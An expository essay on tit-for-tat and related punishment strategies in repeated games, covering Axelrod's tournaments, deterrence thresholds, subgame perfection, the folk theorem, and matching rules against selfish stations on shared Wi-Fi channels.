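# Tit-for-tat punishment in repeated games and network protocols

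## What tit-for-tat is and why protocol designers took it up

Tit-for-tat is a rule for two players who meet repeatedly. A player following it cooperates the first time, then copies the other player's last move. Psychologists and game theorists were studying it in the 1960s, and it became famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments. Network engineers later borrowed it for systems in which nobody is in charge.

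Suppose twenty laptops in one room share a single Wi-Fi channel. If two of them start sending at the same moment, their packets collide and neither gets through. To make collisions rare, each laptop waits a random number of short time slots before it sends, drawn from a range called the contention window. The laptop's own software sets the window, so an owner can shrink it to send sooner and more often than the neighbours. Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues simulated twenty stations with one cheater among them in *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*. The cheater's throughput rose steadily as its window shrank, at the expense of the other nineteen. But a station with a window of 1 sends in every slot, so if two stations do this, every packet collides and nobody in the room gets anything through.

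Game theorists call a single round of such an interaction a stage game. It consists of the players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. The most famous stage game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, with two players and two moves: cooperate (here, keep the agreed window) or defect (shrink it). Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used the payoffs that most later work has kept:

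| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A earns more by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each earns 1 when each could have earned 3. Any four payoffs ranked in this order produce the dilemma. For repeated play, Axelrod also requires that 3 be more than the average of 5 and 0, since otherwise the two could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

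Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It is the only one when the prisoner's dilemma is played once. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto efficient) if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is inefficient because moving from 1 each to 3 each would help both players. An efficient outcome can still be unfair. If A gets 5 and B gets 0, the outcome is efficient because any change that helps B would hurt A.

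The radio channel differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one detail. Once a neighbour transmits in every slot, a station earns zero whatever it does, so it loses nothing by also transmitting in every slot. Čagalj and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of the one-round game has at least one cheater with a window of 1. Either a single cheater takes the whole channel, or several transmit in every slot and nobody gets a packet through.

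### Playing more than once

Laptops in a room send each other many packets, so their interaction resembles a repeated game, in which players play the same stage game over many rounds and each player's moves can depend on what happened before. Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other cannot respond afterward. Moves in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect what happens in the last, so neither player has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires a known last round, so it does not apply when the players don't know when the game will end.

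How much the future matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, interpret δ either as how much a player values the next round compared with this one or as the chance that there will be a next round. Under either interpretation, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 that is 10, so steady mutual cooperation is worth 30 and steady mutual defection 10.

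A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and, in every later round t, repeats the other player's move from round t − 1. The player needs to remember only that one move.

The usual contrast to tit-for-tat is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player's first deviation and then defects for ever. Both rules give a persistent defector the same payoff. With δ = 0.9, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, a total of 14, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. The rules differ in how they punish a single lapse. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5, then 0 during the punishment, then 3 in every later round, a total of 29.3. Against grim trigger, a player who defects once can earn at most 14. Cooperation earns more in these examples because δ is high. At δ = 0.1, permanent defection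 would earn about 5.1 and cooperation about 3.3. The exact thresholds of δ differ between the two rules.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, found that existing research gave little help to someone who wanted to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well. So he invited game theorists to submit programs that would play it against each other. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presents the result as a "primer" on the game.

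Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random. Two programs that cooperated with each other in every round would score 600 each. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504. The top eight programs averaged between 472 and 504, and all were "nice" in Axelrod's sense, meaning they were never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. The best of the other entries averaged 401. Grim trigger, entered as FRIEDMAN, came seventh.

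JOSS, one of the losing entries, illustrates what the others got wrong. It played tit-for-tat, except that it defected one time in ten after the other player had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, its first unprovoked defection set off a chain of alternating retaliation, a second set off another, and from move 26 onward both programs defected every time. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236.

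Axelrod circulated the results and asked for new entries. Sixty-two arrived from six countries, many from computer hobbyists, and this time the entrants did not know how long the games would last. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again and won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. Tit-for-tat never defects first, it answers a defection at once, it returns to cooperating as soon as the other player does, and its behaviour is clear enough for the other player to adapt to.

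In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries' surviving Fortran code working and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat again did best, winning about 63 percent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat with ways to escape mutual retaliation, won most of the others.

### Winning a tournament is not being the best reply

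A tournament winner has the highest average score against one particular field, which is weak evidence of how well it does against any given opponent. Tit-for-tat can at best tie with an opponent, because it defects only after the other player has defected. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, counted wins in the individual pairings of the first tournament and found that tit-for-tat had none. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol, who entered tit-for-tat in the tournament.) Tit-for-tat won on points because it drew so much cooperation out of the other entries.

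Axelrod himself proved that if δ is high enough there is no best strategy independent of what the other player does. The proof needs only two opponents. Against a player who always defects, the best reply is to defect from the first move. Against grim trigger, the best reply is never to defect. No rule can do both, because it has to choose its first move before it knows whom it is facing. The payoffs above, with δ = 0.9, make the point for tit-for-tat:

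| Opponent | Tit-for-tat earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 9 | 10 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 |

The field of competitors matters just as much. Axelrod reported that the sample program sent to prospective entrants, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anybody had submitted it. Rapoport and colleagues replayed the first tournament's scores in a two-stage format, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of the time and the entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30 percent. When Knight and colleagues added a 1 percent chance that a move comes out wrong, Borufsen's entry overtook tit-for-tat but came only tenth. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the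 Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat won none of 50,000 runs of a tournament with 176 strategies. The original fields suited it better. Entrants to the second tournament knew that it had won the first, and Knight and colleagues point out that many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

Networking papers often make a stronger claim for tit-for-tat. Chen and Leneutre, in *Selfishness, Not Always A Nightmare*, call it "the best strategy in non-cooperative environments". *Joint Rate Adaptation and Medium Access in Wireless LANs* (2012) calls it "one of the best strategies", which is easier to defend. The tournaments support neither claim as a general statement about networks, and one published counterexample comes from a communication channel. *Repeated Games, Optimal Channel Capture, and Open Problems for Slotted Multiple Access* (2021) describes contests between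 student-written algorithms on a channel where a packet gets through only if exactly one player sends in that slot. Several students entered tit-for-tat, and it did not win. Two copies of it make the same move in every slot, so they either collide or both stay silent, and each scores zero. Against an algorithm that never transmits, it also stays silent and leaves the channel unused.

Chen and Leneutre's own analysis requires only that no station gains by leaving the agreed settings when all the others follow tit-for-tat. This is an equilibrium condition, and a rule can meet it even if it would lose many tournaments, so the analysis does not need the strong claim.

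### What makes networks a natural home for it

Axelrod began by asking when cooperation can emerge among egoists without a central authority. The question applies almost word for word to an ad hoc wireless network, in which devices communicate directly, without an operator. Chen and Leneutre note that mechanisms for coordination or punishment may be expensive or impossible to build in such a network. Tit-for-tat needs none, because the other devices punish through their ordinary behaviour in the next round.

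Designers also had a practical reason to consider selfish players. The Wi-Fi access rules assume that every device follows them, and Čagalj and colleagues argue that this assumption gets weaker as network adapters become more programmable. They also observe that the quality-of-service extension 802.11e gives users full control of the access parameters.

Neighbouring devices also compete for the same channel repeatedly, and they seldom know when the contact will end. Chen and Leneutre therefore model the channel as a game with an unpredictable end and a δ close to 1. This assumption suits a home or an office better than a railway station, where a laptop may be gone in ten minutes.

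Finally, the players can often see each other's moves. Radio is a broadcast medium, so a station can listen to its neighbours' packets and estimate their contention windows, using only local measurements and remembering only the last stage. In a condensed version of the book, Axelrod stresses that cooperation is more stable the sooner a player can detect the other's choice. But fading and interference on the radio channel can make an honest station look like a cheat, and a good part of the engineering work on tit-for-tat deals with this problem.

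Axelrod's game also differs from a network in that its players meet in pairs, so a player can punish one partner without affecting the others. On a shared channel, one aggressive station hurts everyone, and so does retaliating against it. Protocol designers therefore needed a version of tit-for-tat for many players with more than two moves. Chen and Leneutre have every station copy the most aggressive sender by adopting the smallest window it saw in the previous stage. *Architectural innovation* (2012) generalises tit-for-tat differently, keeping the two moves and having each player cooperate only if at least a fixed number of players cooperated in the previous round.

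Researchers have proposed rules of this kind for many settings. On Wi-Fi channels, users may match each other's contention windows or the time each occupies the channel. Channel time matters because a station that picks a low data rate for reliability holds up everyone else while it transmits. In multihop wireless networks, where devices relay each other's traffic, Milan, Jaramillo and Srikant have every node listen to its relaying neighbours and drop a fraction of the packets of those that misbehave. *Architectural innovation* treats Internet congestion control, the practice of slowing down when a link is full, as a prisoner's dilemma in which tit-for-tat can sustain restraint. Other versions cover gossip broadcast, in which peers pass on pieces of a stream to randomly chosen partners. Hoang and colleagues survey repeated games more broadly, in cellular and ad hoc networks and in cognitive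 radio, where devices look for spectrum that others leave idle. Most of this work is analysis and simulation. The large-scale deployment was BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose clients give most of their upload capacity to the peers that upload to them.

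## When being matched is enough to deter a deviation

A player who leaves the agreed settings gains at once and loses later, when the others follow. Whether the later loss deters the player depends on how big the gain is, how quickly the others respond and how much the player cares about later rounds. A single inequality relates these three factors.

The players run their system at some operating point, a combination of settings such as transmission rates. At the cooperative operating point each player earns U* in every round. A player who deviates in its own favour earns a higher payoff, U_dev, for as long as the others keep to the agreed settings. Once they copy the deviation everybody earns U_match, the deviator included. The number of rounds between the deviation and the response is the detection lag, m. A deviator who never goes back collects U_dev for m rounds and U_match for ever after,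 which is worth

[(1 − δᵐ) U_dev + δᵐ U_match] / (1 − δ)

in total. Staying at the operating point is worth U*/(1 − δ). The threat deters the deviation if staying is worth at least as much, and this rearranges to

δᵐ ≥ (U_dev − U*) / (U_dev − U_match)

Chen and Leneutre compare the same two totals for a selfish Wi-Fi station whose neighbours take m stages to react. They conclude that a very short-sighted station cheats whatever its neighbours threaten, because the left side vanishes as δ approaches 0.

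The ratio on the right is the gain from deviating divided by the whole drop from U_dev to U_match. It is below 1 only if U_match is below U*. Otherwise the response leaves the deviator no worse off than before deviating, and no amount of patience will deter the deviation. If δ is the chance that the game goes on, the left side, δᵐ, is the chance that the game is still running when the response arrives.

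A longer lag therefore raises the patience needed, and it does so quickly. If a deviator gains as much per round before the response as it loses per round afterwards, the ratio is 1/2, and the thresholds are these:

| Detection lag (rounds) | Lowest δ that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.993 |

Shortening the rounds does not help by itself. If a round lasts one second instead of ten, δ moves closer to 1, but ten times as many rounds pass before the others notice, so δᵐ does not change. Deterrence depends on the lag in clock time relative to how long the players expect to stay in contact. With a ratio of 1/2, the response can take up to about 70 percent of the expected remaining contact time and still deter the deviation.

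Chen and Leneutre set δ = 0.9999 with stages of ten seconds. If δ is read as the chance that contact continues for another stage, the average contact lasts nearly 28 hours. A laptop that stays ten minutes on average has a δ of about 0.983, and at a ratio of 1/2 its neighbours would have about seven minutes to respond. The ratio is often much worse than 1/2 on a crowded channel, as the example of the senders below shows.

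### Thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

In the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, U* is 3, U_dev is 5 and U_match is 1. The lag is one round, so the inequality gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Grim trigger needs no further condition, because the other player defects forever after the first defection and the deviator's best response is to keep defecting.

Tit-for-tat leaves a deviator more choice, because it goes back to cooperating as soon as the deviator does. The deviator's move in each round determines what it faces in the next, so a best reply is to always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − δ²). Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ), which is at least as much if 5 ≤ 3(1 + δ), or δ ≥ 2/3.

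A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, when it cooperates while its opponent defects. The lapse brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2, which gives the same threshold as before, δ ≥ 2/3.

When the discount factor δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger sustains cooperation but tit-for-tat does not. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and permanent defection 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 7.8.

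The two thresholds differ because of these particular payoffs. They are equal whenever the highest and lowest payoffs have the same sum as the two middle ones, as with 3, 2, 1 and 0. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of lecture notes, works through a dilemma in which grim trigger and tit-for-tat both need δ ≥ 1/2. The most studied example is the donation game, in which each player can help the other at a cost c to itself, and the help is worth b > c to the recipient. Mutual help gives each player b − c and mutual refusal gives 0. Both thresholds are c/b.

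The donation game is additive, meaning that a player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own move and a part that depends on the other's. Without discounting, total payoffs in such a game depend only on how often each player makes each move. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) use this in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* to show that a strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does, is an equilibrium if no opponent that repeats one fixed move does better against it than the strategy does against itself. The result covers games with any finite number of moves. For tit-for-tat in the donation game, this leaves only the comparison between always helping, which earns b − c a round, and never helping, which earns 0.

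This shortcut does not work for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat averages 2.5 a round, which is more than 2, the midpoint between the payoffs for steady cooperation and steady defection. Alternation is therefore harder to deter than permanent defection.

These thresholds all assume an opponent who cares about its payoff, but tit-for-tat also limits the damage from one who does not. Each time the opponent defects while tit-for-tat cooperates, it gains a 5-point lead. It cannot do this again until it has cooperated against a defection, which gives the 5 points back. Its lead therefore never exceeds 5, and in an infinite game without discounting the players' average payoffs are equal. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that exact equality cannot be guaranteed once the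 players discount the future. At δ = 0.9, for example, a permanent defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9.

### Would the wronged player retaliate?

A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that a player would rather not carry out, because nobody has to carry out a threat if nobody deviates. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because its strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the players never expected to reach.

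Suppose that A defects once against B and that both then follow tit-for-tat. In the next round B copies the defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in each later round, so the alternation never ends. If B retaliates, its payoffs therefore alternate between 5 and 0, starting with 5. If B cooperates instead, both players cooperate from that round on, and B earns 3 per round. At δ = 0.9, B's total discounted payoff is 26.3 if it retaliates and 30 if it forgives.

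B prefers to retaliate only if 5/(1 − δ²) ≥ 3/(1 − δ), or δ ≤ 2/3. Deterrence requires δ ≥ 2/3, so both conditions hold only at δ = 2/3. Even then, tit-for-tat fails after a round in which both players defected. It has them defect forever, which is worth 3 to each, but a player who cooperates once instead starts the alternating pattern and earns 6. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect at any δ.

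Tit-for-tat comes closer to being subgame perfect in the donation game. Helping one more time costs c now and brings b a round later, which is worth δb today. A player refrains from cheating if δb is at least c, and is willing to punish if δb is at most c. Both conditions hold only if δ = c/b, and then the player is indifferent between helping and not helping in every round. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* derives the same kind of single-value condition and calls it "an unrealistic knife-edge condition".

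A protocol designer can rely on programmed retaliation as long as owners cannot change the software, but the worry about selfish owners arose because devices are programmable. An owner whose device has just suffered a deviation would do better to switch retaliation off, and a deviator who expects this has little reason to fear punishment.

One repair is contrite tit-for-tat, which keeps track of who is in the wrong. Each player has a standing, good or bad, and everyone starts with a good one. Defecting puts a player in bad standing, unless that player was in good standing and the other was in bad standing. Cooperating restores good standing. A player defects only when its own standing is good and the other's is bad. If A defects once, B defects in the next round while A accepts the punishment by cooperating, and both cooperate from then on.

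B now has no reason to forgive early, because retaliation earns 5 instead of 3 and has no later cost. A accepts the punishment if waiting for cooperation to resume is worth at least as much as defecting again, which requires 3δ ≥ 1. The condition for not defecting in the first place is still stricter, so with these payoffs contrite tit-for-tat is subgame perfect for every δ of at least 2/3. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) found it as good as tit-for-tat at invading a population of defectors and much better at recovering from accidental wrong moves. It is vulnerable to misperception, since a player who misreads a move ends up with a different view of who is in bad standing.

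Evolutionary work also considers strategies that tolerate accidents. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population using it resists invasion by small numbers of players using another. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a modified tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable when players sometimes err. Unconditional defection is also stable under these conditions, so stability under mistakes does not by itself favour cooperation.

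A second repair is for both players to defect for k rounds after any deviation and then return to cooperation. Defecting is each player's best reply to the other's defection, so neither gains by ending the punishment early, and the threat is credible. A deviator gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the k punishment rounds, so the threat deters if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. One round of punishment is never enough for these payoffs. Two rounds require δ ≥ 0.618, three require δ ≥ 0.544, and the threshold falls towards grim trigger's 1/2 as k grows. A short mutual punishment thus works over a wider range of δ than tit-for-tat.

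### Two senders on one channel

Most settings in a network can be adjusted by degrees. For example, a device can transmit slightly more often than agreed, and its incentive to do so differs from its incentive to defect outright.

Suppose two devices share a channel divided into time slots. In each slot, device i transmits with probability t_i, and its packet gets through only if device j stays silent, so its expected payoff per slot is t_i(1 − t_j). If both use the same probability t, each earns t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. In a single round, neither would stay at 1/2, because transmitting more often earns more as long as the other device is sometimes silent. If both transmit in every slot, they earn nothing.

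(Taking turns would be better still, giving each device half the slots without collisions. But the devices would have to agree on whose turn it is, so the comparison here is among equal and constant probabilities.)

Suppose both devices follow the matching rule, the version of tit-for-tat in which each player adopts the most aggressive setting it saw in the last round. One device raises its probability from 1/2 to 1/2 + e. In the first round it earns (1/2 + e)/2, which is e/2 more than before. One round later the other device matches it, and from then on each earns (1/2 + e)(1/2 − e) = 1/4 − e², which is e² less than before. The general test becomes

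δ ≥ (e/2) / (e/2 + e²) = 1/(1 + 2e)

| Size of deviation, e | Gain in first round | Loss in each later round | δ needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

Small deviations are the hardest to deter because t(1 − t) is flat at its peak. When both devices move slightly away from 1/2 together, they lose almost nothing, but the device that moves first gains in proportion to the size of its step. With a step of 0.01, it gains fifty times as much in the first round as it loses in each later one. For any δ below 1, a small enough step is profitable, so no such δ deters every deviation from t = 1/2.

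A deviator's best step on this channel is e = (1 − δ)/(4δ), or about 0.028 at δ = 0.9. An impatient device takes a much larger step. If one device has δ = 0.5 and the other is patient, the impatient one moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and the patient one matches it. From the second round on, each earns 0.1875, a quarter less than before. Chen and Leneutre reach the same conclusion for Wi-Fi, where a short-sighted station chooses the contention window that suits its own δ and lowers everyone's performance.

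The matching rule can still hold the devices close to the best point. Start from any common probability t. A device that goes up by e gains e(1 − t) in the first round, and when the other device matches it, its payoff drops by e(t + e). The threat deters if δ ≥ (1 − t)/(t + e). The condition is strictest for very small steps, and there it becomes

t ≥ 1/(1 + δ)

At or above this point, a device also gains nothing by increasing how often it transmits in several gradual steps. The best equal outcome that the rule can sustain is t = 1/(1 + δ). The devices then transmit a little too often, and their payoff falls short of the ideal by a fraction ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))².

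| δ | Best t the rule can hold | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.588 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 44% |

With a detection lag of m rounds, δᵐ replaces δ. At δ = 0.9 and a lag of five rounds, the best sustainable t rises to about 0.63 and the loss rises from 0.3 percent to 6.6 percent. The loss is negligible for patient devices that respond quickly, but it becomes significant when contacts are short or measurements are slow.

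Lu and Wright (2010) find the same pattern in pricing. In *Tacit collusion with price-matching punishments*, they study firms that match the lowest price any of them charged in the previous period. The highest price the firms can sustain this way is always below the monopoly price, which would maximize their joint profit. A low price is the aggressive setting for firms, just as a high transmission probability is for the two devices.

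Lu and Wright also give conditions under which price matching is subgame perfect, which two-move tit-for-tat generally is not. The two-sender channel suggests why graded matching does better here. Once one device starts transmitting more, it does not come back down, so the other cannot restore the old arrangement by forgiving it. Transmitting less would only leave the deviator more free slots. Matching is then the other device's best reply, and the threat is credible as long as neither device ever goes below 1/(1 + δ). The drawback is that each increase is permanent, even if a faulty measurement caused it.

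A harsher threat would keep both devices at the exact optimum. Suppose each responds to any deviation, however small, by transmitting in every slot for ever. Both then earn nothing, so a deviator does best to transmit in every slot of the first round. It earns 1/2 once instead of 1/4 in every round, which is no gain if δ ≥ 1/2. A device with δ = 0.5 would therefore keep to t = 1/2, whereas under the matching rule it would settle at 0.667. But under this threat a single misread signal would shut the channel down permanently, so designers prefer matching despite the small loss.

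More senders make the large deviations harder to deter too. With n senders, the best probability for all of them to use is 1/n. A sender that transmits in every slot gets a packet through whenever the other n − 1 are silent, until they match it and everybody earns nothing. The ratio in the general test is then 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two senders and 0.95 for twenty. If the laptop that stays ten minutes on average had nineteen neighbours, they would have about half a minute to respond, compared with seven minutes at a ratio of 1/2.

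### The folk theorem

In the examples so far, more patience always widened the range of outcomes the players could sustain. The general result is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally before anyone published a proof.

In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) proved a version that uses grim punishment. If a feasible set of average payoffs gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, and δ is high enough, the players can sustain those payoffs by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after any deviation. The threat is credible because no player gains by deviating alone from a stage-game equilibrium.

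Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) went further in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showing that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are individually rational, meaning that each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. With three or more players, the theorem also requires, roughly, that the group can reward or punish each player separately. This condition is hard to meet on a shared channel, where one station's retaliation affects all the others.

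The folk theorem allows mutual cooperation in equilibrium, but also many other outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible averages above 1 for both. Suppose B always cooperates and A defects in every second round, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. After that B would get only 1 a round, so B does at least as well by keeping to the pattern when the discount factor δ is about 0.843 or more.

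Inefficient patterns can be stable as well. The players might cooperate in only one round out of ten and defect in the other nine, for an average payoff of 1.2 each per round. A player who defects in the cooperative round gains 2 but forgoes 2 every ten rounds from then on. The pattern is stable if δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/2, or δ ≥ 0.933, the same threshold as for a ten-round detection lag. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ.

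Greater patience makes more outcomes stable, but it doesn't guarantee that players reach the efficient one. The 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Repeated Games* note that analysts sometimes simply assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. This assumption is more plausible for a network protocol, because the designer can write the operating point into the standard. When the best settings depend on how many devices are present, the devices need a way to find them, so Chen and Leneutre add a separate search procedure to their equilibrium analysis.

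The slides also list the other ingredients: players must learn enough about past moves to base punishment on them, and they must be willing to punish. The first does not require players to see moves immediately. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves folk theorems for players who learn of each other's moves after random delays. Random delays are a problem because one player may react to a deviation that another has not yet heard of. In the paper's equilibria, players wait to respond until everyone very likely has the relevant information. Waiting lengthens the detection lag, but greater patience makes up for it.

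### A known last round

Friedman's folk theorem assumes a game with no fixed end. If the players know which round is last, the prisoner's dilemma has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both defect in every round.

The proof works backward from the last round to the first. At each step, mutual defection in later rounds adds the same amount to every entry in the payoff table, so it does not change the comparison between cooperating and defecting. The argument therefore holds for any finite number of rounds.

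Reinhard Selten made the result famous in 1978 as the chainstore paradox. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, presents it with twenty markets. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each market in turn and can either fight it, at a cost, or share the market. In the last market, fighting has no further use, so the store shares. The competitor in the nineteenth market knows this and has no reason to fear a fight either. The same reasoning applies back to the first market, so the store shares in every one, although one would expect it to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

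People often cooperate early in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which does not fit the theory. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the two often cooperated. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) summarises the later experiments, in which players cooperate more at the start when the game is longer. Cooperation then declines as the end approaches, a decline that fits the theory.

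In a hundred rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 300. The best possible reply, defecting only in the last round, earns 302. If both players reason backward from the last round to the first and so always defect, they earn 100 each. That reasoning is valid, but players who follow it give up two thirds of what they could earn by cooperating, in pursuit of gains of less than one percent.

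The backward-induction argument against cooperation in a finite game also assumes that each player is certain of the other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that if there is a slight chance that a player's payoffs differ from those in the table, a long but finite game can have equilibria that come close to any individually rational payoffs. As a simplified example, suppose a player in a hundred-round game thinks that the other follows tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. Playing tit-for-tat earns 300 against tit-for-tat and 99 against constant defection, while always defecting earns 104 and 100. Tit-for-tat is the better choice if p is above 1/197, about half a percent. A selfish opponent then has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player, at least until the last few rounds.

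The unravelling also depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium, and the two-sender channel has several. For example, if one device transmits in every slot and the other stays silent, neither can gain by changing its own behaviour. The devices can therefore transmit with probability 1/2 until two rounds are left, then reward cooperation by giving each device the whole channel for one round. If a device deviates before then, the other takes the channel for all the remaining rounds. The deviator gains at most 1/4 and loses its round alone on the channel, worth 1. Cooperation therefore survives a known last round, although the devices have to remember more than tit-for-tat requires.

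The usual reply is that the players do not know when the game will end. If another round always follows with probability δ, every round looks the same, and there is no known last round from which to start the backward argument. With the standard payoffs, a δ of 2/3 is enough for tit-for-tat, which means an average of only three rounds.

The reply requires that the game have no known upper limit. If both players of a prisoner's dilemma are sure that it cannot go beyond round 1,000, backward induction starts from that round, even if the game will probably stop much earlier. Suppose two phones on a railway platform forward each other's packets, which uses some battery, and both owners know that the last train leaves at midnight. This is the donation game with a known limit, so in theory neither phone should forward any packets. In practice, if the owners behave like the people in the experiments,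 the phones will forward packets for most of the evening and stop shortly before the train arrives.

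## Matching the most aggressive sender on a Wi-Fi channel

Wi-Fi stations seldom have a known last round, so backward induction has no starting point and the matching rule may work. How well it works depends on how the contention window affects each station's share of the channel.

### How the window divides the channel

A station with a packet to send draws a whole number at random between 0 and W − 1, where W is its contention window. It counts down by one in each idle slot, pauses while another station transmits, and sends when it reaches zero. If no acknowledgement arrives, it assumes a collision, doubles its window up to a maximum and draws again. After a success it returns to its starting window. In *Real-Time Misbehavior Detection in IEEE 802.11e Based WLANs* (2014), normal stations first draw from 0 to 15, and their range can grow to 0 to 1,023.

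A cheat can skip the doubling and keep W fixed. Its average draw is then (W − 1)/2, so it sends once in every (W + 1)/2 slots, counting another station's whole transmission as a single slot. The probability that it sends in any given slot is

τ = 2/(W + 1)

A window of 1 gives τ = 1, a window of 16 gives 0.118, and a window of 336 gives 0.006. If twenty stations all use a window of 16, only about 9 percent of packets avoid a collision. With a window of 336, about 89 percent do, but the channel is silent more often.

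A station gets more throughput by shrinking its window while the others keep theirs, unless another station already transmits in every slot. So every equilibrium of the one-round game includes a station with W = 1, which transmits in every slot, as Čagalj and colleagues found. The others then get no throughput whatever window they choose, so there are many such equilibria. Two cheats who can pick any window up to 1,024 have 2,047. In 2,046 of these one station takes the whole channel, and in the remaining one both choose 1 and throughput is zero. Čagalj and colleagues still consider zero throughput the most likely outcome, because every cheat tries to get as much of the channel as it can.

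### The matching rule and its equilibria

Chen and Leneutre start from what a station earns per unit of time:

u = τ[(1 − p)g − e] / T

Here p is the chance that a packet collides, g the value of a delivered packet, e the energy cost of sending one, and T the average length of a slot. They set g to 1 and e to 0.01. With 8,184-bit packets on a 1 Mbit/s channel, an empty slot lasts 50 microseconds, one with a successful transmission about 9 milliseconds, and one with a collision about 8.6 milliseconds, so a collision wastes as much time as about 170 empty slots.

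If all stations use the same window, the payoff has a single peak, at a window W*. Below W* the stations lose too much time to collisions, and above it they lose too much to silence. *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs* (Banchs, Ortin and colleagues, 2013) gives the good approximation W* ≈ n√(2t/σ) − 1 for stations that do not double their windows, where n is the number of stations, t the length of a transmission and σ the length of an empty slot. The best window therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of stations. For twenty stations with the timings above, it is about 375. Chen and Leneutre find 336 because their stations double their windows after collisions and so can start with smaller ones.

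Under the matching rule, each station copies the smallest contention window from the last round. Stations have reason to do this because one with a larger window than its neighbour's sends less often and is more likely to collide when it does send, so it gets a lower payoff. If all stations hear each other and measure correctly, their windows are equal after one round.

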